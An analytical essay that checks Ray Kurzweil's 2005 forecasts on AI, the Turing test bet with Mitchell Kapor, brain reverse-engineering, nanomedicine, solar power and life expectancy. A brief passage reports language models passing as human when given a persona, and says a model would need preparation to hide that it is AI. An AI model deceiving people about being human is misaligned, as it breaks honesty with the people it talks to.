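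Developers then train the model to give answers that people rate highly. They also give it mathematics and programming problems, among others, whose solutions can be checked, and strengthen whatever led to correct answers. None of this requires anyone to understand how the brain thinks, or even how the finished network works. The network's units are loosely based on nerve cells, an idea from the 1940s, but the design did not come from brain scans.

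Kurzweil had come closer to this method before the TED talk, in *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"* (2002). He rejected expert systems, which follow rules written by people, and expected massively parallel, self-organizing machines, which he thought could learn partly by observing human interaction on the web. But he also expected them to consist of many systems, each built by a different method, like the regions of the brain, whereas modern language models rely mainly on one general training method.

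If machines match his description of 2029 by that year, Kurzweil will deserve credit for the forecast, because he specified what computers would do and when. His date was early but not unique. By his own account, AI experts at a 2006 conference most often expected a computer to pass the Turing test in 25 or 50 years.

A correct date for machine intelligence would support Kurzweil's confidence in growing computing power, which made the training possible, but it would lend little support to his forecasts that depend on understanding the brain. He could say he expected a change of method, since he told the audience that nobody can predict which project will succeed. For computing hardware, he had a long measured trend to back this up. He had nothing similar for machine intelligence, and the trend he offered for software, in the resolution of brain scans, had little to do with the eventual result.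 Models of the brain are still so incomplete that the 2029 forecast would be in serious doubt if it depended on them.

### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

Three years before the talk, Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) set the stake at $20,000, which will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

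The rules, in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), are much stricter than those of most Turing tests. Each man, or someone acting for him, sits on a committee with a third member who holds a middle position. The committee picks three judges and three people for the computer to compete against, none of whom the judges may know. Each judge then exchanges text messages with all four candidates for two hours apiece, so a single trial involves 24 hours of interviews. The candidates may invent their life histories. To pass, the computer must meet two conditions:

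- At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
- Its median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three people, after each judge has ranked the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human).

The second condition is demanding, because even if the judges could not tell the candidates apart and ranked them at random, the computer would meet it only somewhat more than half the time. A full session has at least three trials, and the rules do not specify how many the computer has to pass. Kurzweil can call for a session early if he raises the money, and the last session will take place in 2029.

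The bet is still open, although people have claimed for years that machines have passed some version of the test. One such claim was about Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old boy. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil was unimpressed by the chatbot, posted a transcript and predicted a long period of dubious claims.

Recent models are far more convincing. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then pick the human. The judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the person 73 percent of the time when it had instructions to adopt a persona, and 36 percent when it did not.

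Kapor's judges would have two hours with each candidate, so they could return to earlier answers, look for contradictions and watch for knowledge that no single person would have. Kurzweil wrote in 2002 that a machine would have to surpass human intelligence to pass, because defending a made-up history is harder than defending a real one. Weak visual perception would matter little in a text-only test, but inconsistency could give a machine away. Somebody would also have to prepare a model for the test, since companies generally train their chatbots to admit that they are AI.

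Forecasters have favored Kurzweil. In a count from before October 2026, 524 people on the forecasting site Metaculus together gave him an 85 percent chance of winning, in response to the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020). A smaller group was less confident about a similar question. Its median date for an AI to pass a long, adversarial Turing test was April 2029, which leaves a substantial chance that no AI will pass by the deadline.

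Kurzweil has already argued that a narrow loss would leave his vision of the future "essentially correct". In his 2010 essay, he described a film he was making in which Ramona fails the test in 2029, Kapor wins the bet, and Ramona passes in 2033. He reasoned that Kapor was implying the forecast was off by centuries, if it ever came true. But Kapor bet only that no computer would pass by 2029. On the scale used for the talk's forecasts, a pass in 2033 would count as "came true late".

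## Checking the forecasts for the brain, medicine and nanotechnology

### How far brain scanning has come

Kurzweil forecast that scientists would reverse-engineer the brain by the 2020s. He based this on a claim that the spatial and temporal resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year. AI developers managed without a detailed model of the brain, but the forecast also concerned neuroscience.

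Scanners have improved far more slowly. In 2005 a good hospital MRI machine could image a living brain in cubes about a millimeter wide. Twenty-one annual doublings would have shrunk the cubes to half a nanometer, the width of a few atoms. Even if each doubling had only halved a cube's volume, the cubes would now be 8 micrometers wide, smaller than many nerve cells. The best research machines still produce cubes a few tenths of a millimeter wide.

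Recording from animals, with electrodes or microscopes, has improved faster. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimated that the amount of data researchers can capture at once from living neurons had grown about 100-fold since 2008. That is a doubling roughly every two and a half years, whereas annual doubling would have meant growth of about 130,000-fold. Nobody has yet recorded 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once. Researchers have come closest with the larval zebrafish, at about 80 percent, and the worm *C. elegans*, at about half.

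### Wiring maps

Researchers have made more progress on connectomes, which are maps of every neuron in a piece of tissue and the connections (synapses) between them. To make one, they preserve a dead brain, cut it into very thin slices and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.

| Animal | Neurons | Largest detailed map |
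|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 302 | Whole nervous system, in about ten individuals |
| Fruit fly | 166,700 | Whole brain and nerve cord |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimeter, 0.2 percent of the brain |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimeter, less than a millionth of the brain |

The fly figures come from UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* (2026), a release from Britain's public research funder. The team cut the poppy-seed-sized nervous system into 66 pieces and photographed them for a year with seven electron microscopes. The finished map has 124 million connections. The human sample is much less complete. By 2025, people had fully checked only 104 of its about 16,000 neurons.

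Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing one neuron fell from $16,500 for the original worm map, published in 1986, to about $100 for recent zebrafish work. That is equivalent to halving roughly every five years. At $100 a neuron, reconstructing a mouse brain would cost about $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. Images of the human brain would fill more than two billion terabytes.

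### Why a map is not an understanding

A wiring map made with an electron microscope shows where neurons meet, but little about the molecules that determine how strongly one neuron affects another. It also leaves out neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole circuits behave, and it captures connections at a single moment, though they keep changing as a living animal learns. Recordings of neural activity fill some of these gaps. But a model can reproduce the same recording with many different settings, so researchers also have to switch neurons on and off and watch what changes.

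The worm is the best evidence that these gaps matter. It has just 302 neurons, and their wiring has been available for 40 years, but models still reproduce only some of its behaviors. Models of the whole fruit fly brain correctly predict which neurons take part in feeding and grooming.

The most useful mouse data combine wiring and activity. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (2025) presents recordings of about 75,000 neurons in a mouse watching videos, and a map of half a billion synapses in the same tissue. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (2025) describes a neural network, trained on the recordings, that could predict how the neurons would respond to new kinds of images. Other researchers then used that network to look for rules in the wiring. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex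 receptive fields* (2026) links the connections in one layer of the cortex to how well neurons tolerate changes in an image. This work is reverse-engineering in Kurzweil's sense, but it covers one five-hundredth of a mouse brain, and the predictive network is hard to interpret.

Larger simulations exist, but they reflect less knowledge of the brain than their size suggests. In November 2025 the Allen Institute, a research organization in Seattle, announced a simulation of the whole mouse cortex with almost 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. It ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Tadashi Yamazaki, one of the project's leaders, called it "only the first step". No complete map of a mouse cortex exists, so the team built the simulation from databases of cell types and typical connections.

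The roughly 15 brain regions that Kurzweil counted as modeled had only early, partial models. The model of hearing he showed was probably the work of the engineer Lloyd Watts, whose company Audience later sold chips that removed background noise from phone calls. Engineers reused the brain's methods in that case, but doing so did not bring them closer to modeling the rest of the brain.

The forecast is not due until the end of 2029, but it will almost certainly prove false. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a mammal's brain will remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future.

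### The robotic red blood cell

Kurzweil's main example of medical nanotechnology was the respirocyte, an artificial red blood cell that Robert Freitas designed on paper in 1995 and 1996. Freitas called it a "relatively simple" device in an essay on the site Writings by Ray Kurzweil. *Species Respirocytes* (Freitas, 2000) described a diamond-like sphere one micrometer across, made of 18 billion precisely placed atoms. It would hold gas at 1,000 atmospheres, run on glucose from the blood and carry a computer. Each would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural red cells.

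Kurzweil said that someone who replaced 10 percent of their red cells with respirocytes could sprint for 15 minutes without taking a breath, or sit at the bottom of a pool for four hours. The four-hour figure makes sense only if he meant 10 percent by volume. A person has roughly 25 trillion red cells and uses about a quarter of a liter of oxygen a minute at rest. A full respirocyte holds at most 9 billion oxygen molecules, so replacing one cell in ten would supply less than a liter of oxygen, enough for under four minutes. Replacing a tenth of the cells' volume would take more than a hundred times as many respirocytes.

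Nobody has built a respirocyte. The design requires machinery that can place atoms one by one into a diamond structure, and no such machinery exists. Kurzweil called respirocytes and Freitas's robotic white blood cells "2020-circa scenarios", and that forecast was false.

### What microscopic robots can do in 2026

The smallest robots with their own computers are still far larger than Freitas's respirocytes. Penn Engineering's *Penn and Michigan Create World's Smallest Programmable, Autonomous Robots* (2025) gives their size as about 200 by 300 by 50 micrometers, which is nearly six million times the volume of a respirocyte. They swim, sense their surroundings, respond independently and cost a penny each. Researchers still hope to use them in medicine, but they are far too wide for the body's smallest blood vessels, which are about as wide as a red cell.

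Other devices are small enough but have no computer. In November 2026 researchers at Caltech reported on BrainBots, biodegradable capsules 250 nanometers across that carry drugs into the brain. According to TechSpot's *A Caltech nanorobot got cancer drugs into mouse brains, and Parkinson's could*, strands of DNA on the surface stick to the cells that separate the blood from the brain. Infrared light shone through the skull heats the capsules and pushes them toward those cells, which carry them into the brain. In mice with brain cancer, about five times as much of the drug reached the brain with the light on as with it off, and the tumors grew more slowly. The researchers have given no date for a human trial.

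DNA devices have reached a similar stage. Nanowerk (2026) described a pyramid-shaped DNA structure that releases a cancer drug in the acidic conditions typical of a tumor. Its makers have tested it in mice. Larger, magnetically guided robots have traveled through the blood vessels of pigs and sheep, according to Briefly's *Tiny robots swim through blood, deliver drugs*. In that article, Wei Gao, who leads the BrainBot team, called the work "compelling but still preclinical".

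At TED, Kurzweil said his nanobots were less futuristic than they sounded because "these things have already been done in animals". Twenty-one years later, most of this work is still done in animals. The main exception is the lipid nanoparticle, a fatty bubble about 100 nanometers wide that carried the mRNA in Covid vaccines into billions of people from late 2020. It fits the date he forecast well, but it is a passive carrier, and doctors had been giving drugs in similar bubbles since the 1990s.

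The nanobots he forecast for 2029 would have to do much more, because he expected them to create virtual reality from inside the brain. The nearest existing technology is the surgical brain implant, which typically reads from about a thousand electrodes or fewer and lets paralyzed people control a computer. The forecast is not yet due, but it will almost certainly prove false, since even a finished device would need years of human trials.

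Kurzweil now advises Subsense, a brain-interface company, but he also describes the merger of people and machines more loosely. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he called putting language into a machine "a way of us expanding who we are". In 2005, he similarly said that people were already "in some sense" merging with their technology. Merging in this looser sense doesn't fulfill the forecast, because it was already happening when he made it.

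### Making things from cheap materials

The forecast that people in the 2020s would make almost anything they need also depends on machines that build with atoms. The idea comes from the engineer Eric Drexler, whose designs Kurzweil showed on stage. Drexler proposed molecular assemblers, which would hold reactive molecules in exactly the right position to bond.

The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a form of carbon, argued in a published exchange with Drexler in 2003 that this could not work. He said that controlling a reaction means controlling all the atoms around it, and there is no room for that many mechanical fingers. Drexler answered that living cells already build proteins with molecular machines. Both had a point. Cells prove that programmable construction at this scale is possible, but they work in water with a limited range of materials, which is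 far from a box that turns cheap feedstock into a laptop.

Chemists have since built simple molecular machines, including one that joins a few amino acids in a set order, but none makes useful products. Chip factories work at nanometer scale, but each costs billions of dollars and makes only chips. 3D printers use ordinary plastics and metals. The forecast is not yet due, but it has no realistic prospect of coming true by the end of 2029.

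### Solar energy

Kurzweil opened the talk by saying that 0.03 percent of the sunlight falling on the earth would meet all the world's energy needs in 2030. The arithmetic was sound, since that share of the sunlight reaching the ground is about 36 terawatts and the world uses around 20. He said solar panels were too heavy, expensive and inefficient for this, and looked to nano-engineered designs to solve these problems.

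Solar power did become cheap, with panel prices falling by more than 90 percent since 2005. According to the energy research group Ember, solar supplied 6.9 percent of the world's electricity in 2024 and 8.8 percent in the first half of 2025. Electricity is about a fifth of the energy people use, so solar's share of all energy was about 2 percent.

The technology responsible was crystalline silicon, which Kurzweil wanted to replace. It was already the standard material in 2005 and accounts for well over 90 percent of new solar panels. Manufacturers made it cheaper through larger factories, thinner wafers and many small improvements. The panels are still heavy sheets of glass and silicon, though a defender of the forecast could point out that many current cells contain an insulating layer only one or two nanometers thick. Batteries have taken most of the role he gave to nano-engineered fuel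 cells.

Kurzweil's scenario for 2029 included widely distributed solar panels made by nanobots. The forecast is not yet due, but it will probably prove partly true, since solar panels are already widespread, though nanobots don't make them.

### Three medical examples

Kurzweil supported his optimism about medicine with three treatments that had worked in animals or were about to enter human trials.

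The first was a gene he called the fat insulin receptor gene, which helps the body store fat. Blüher, Kahn and Kahn (2003), in *Extended longevity in mice lacking the insulin receptor in adipose tissue*, had removed the receptor from the fat cells of mice. The animals ate normally, stayed lean and lived 18 percent longer. Kurzweil hoped for a drug that would let people eat as much as they liked, and he said four or five drug companies were interested, but no drug that works this way has reached patients. The idea also became less attractive when Kahn's laboratory removed the receptor from fat more precisely and the mice lost nearly all their fat tissue and developed diabetes and liver disease. Effective weight-loss drugs did arrive, with semaglutide in 2021 and tirzepatide in 2023, but they work mainly by reducing appetite.

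He also said a gene therapy "that actually cures pulmonary hypertension", a fatal disease of the blood vessels in the lungs, was going to human trials. He probably meant a treatment from a company partly owned by United Therapeutics, on whose board he sat. Doctors took cells from a patient's blood, added a gene that helps vessels relax and returned the cells to the lungs. The first trial, with results published in 2015, treated seven people and had no comparison group. The patients could walk somewhat farther for several months, but the treatment cured none of them. No gene therapy for the disease is on the market.

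Gene-based medicine has done better than this example. In 2018 US regulators approved the first drug based on RNA interference, a gene-silencing method that Kurzweil also mentioned, and in 2023 they approved a gene-editing treatment for sickle-cell disease. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a gene-editing therapy that they had spent about six months designing for him alone.

The diabetes device was a capsule with pores a few nanometers wide, apparently the work of the bioengineer Tejal Desai. Insulin could pass out through the pores, but the antibodies that would attack the insulin-making cells inside could not get in. The device controlled diabetes in rats but never became a treatment. In 2025 the drug company Vertex gave up on a capsule built on the same principle because the cells inside made too little insulin in patients. Vertex had more success without a capsule. Ten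 of the 12 people who received a full dose of its lab-grown cells no longer needed insulin after a year, although they had to take drugs to suppress their immune systems.

### Why trials set the pace

Kurzweil expected medicine to speed up once biology became a kind of information technology. The drug rentosertib, for a scarring disease of the lungs, shows that speedup in discovery but not in human trials. Insilico Medicine used AI to find both the biological target and the molecule, and says it went from target to candidate drug in about 18 months. People first took the drug in late 2021. A trial in 71 patients then gave encouraging results, and on 9 September 2026 the company dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well.

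Human testing will therefore have lasted eight or nine years, several times as long as the discovery work. Better computers can help researchers choose patients and drugs more wisely, but a trial to test whether a drug slows a disease over a year still takes at least a year.

### Life expectancy

Kurzweil said life expectancy would "move up very rapidly in the years ahead". According to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*, the world average rose from about 68 years in 2005 to 73.3 in 2024. That is a little over three months per year, compared with nearly five between 1950 and 2005. Much of the recent gain came from fewer deaths among children and better treatment of HIV in poorer countries.

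The United States did worse. Life expectancy there rose from about 77.5 years in 2005 to a record 79.0 in 2024, a gain of about one month per year. Drug overdoses and then the pandemic account for part of the shortfall.

Gains in life expectancy have also slowed in countries without those problems. In *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (2024), Jay Olshansky and colleagues studied the United States, Hong Kong and the eight countries with the longest-lived populations from 1990 to 2019. They found that improvement had slowed in most of them, and concluded that no more than 15 percent of women and 5 percent of men were likely to reach 100 unless medicine could slow aging itself. In *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (2025), Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas studied people born between 1939 and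 2000 in 23 rich countries. They forecast that life expectancy would rise 37 to 52 percent more slowly from one birth year to the next than it had for people born earlier in the twentieth century. More than half of the slowdown came from deaths before the age of five, which are now so rare that preventing more of them would add little to life expectancy.

Both studies extend past trends, so neither rules out a breakthrough. But two decades is a fair test of "the years ahead", and the forecast is false because life expectancy rose more slowly than before.

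### The 2032 forecast

In 2026 Kurzweil made a much bolder claim, which is not in the TED talk. He predicted that by about 2032 medicine will reach "longevity escape velocity", the point at which research adds at least a year of life for every year that passes. Gefen (2026), in *'By 2032, we will defeat aging'*, noted that people would still die from accidents, violence and infections.

Kurzweil's reasoning depends on replacing slow human trials with simulations. In The News International's *Will aging end by 2032?* (2026), he said computers would generate and test millions of possible treatments for every problem, and that trials on "simulated humans" would be happening by 2030. But a simulation can only test what its makers know how to model, and many drugs fail in people because of unanticipated effects. If researchers still need human trials, a drug that enters them now and moves at rentosertib's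 pace would reach patients in about 2034.

Some early work aims at aging itself. The News International reported that Life Biosciences, a Boston company, planned the first human trial of partial reprogramming in 2026, for people with optic nerve damage. The treatment uses a virus to deliver three genes that can return cells to a younger state. Gefen pointed out that most such research is still in cells, animals or small preliminary trials, and that much of it targets particular diseases of old age.

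Reaching Kurzweil's threshold would also require life expectancy to rise by a year every year, far faster than it has been rising. The News International illustrated current progress with a gain of five months for each year lived, but life expectancy at birth has been rising by about three months a year worldwide and one month a year in the United States. Americans aged 65 gained only about one year of remaining life between 2005 and 2024.
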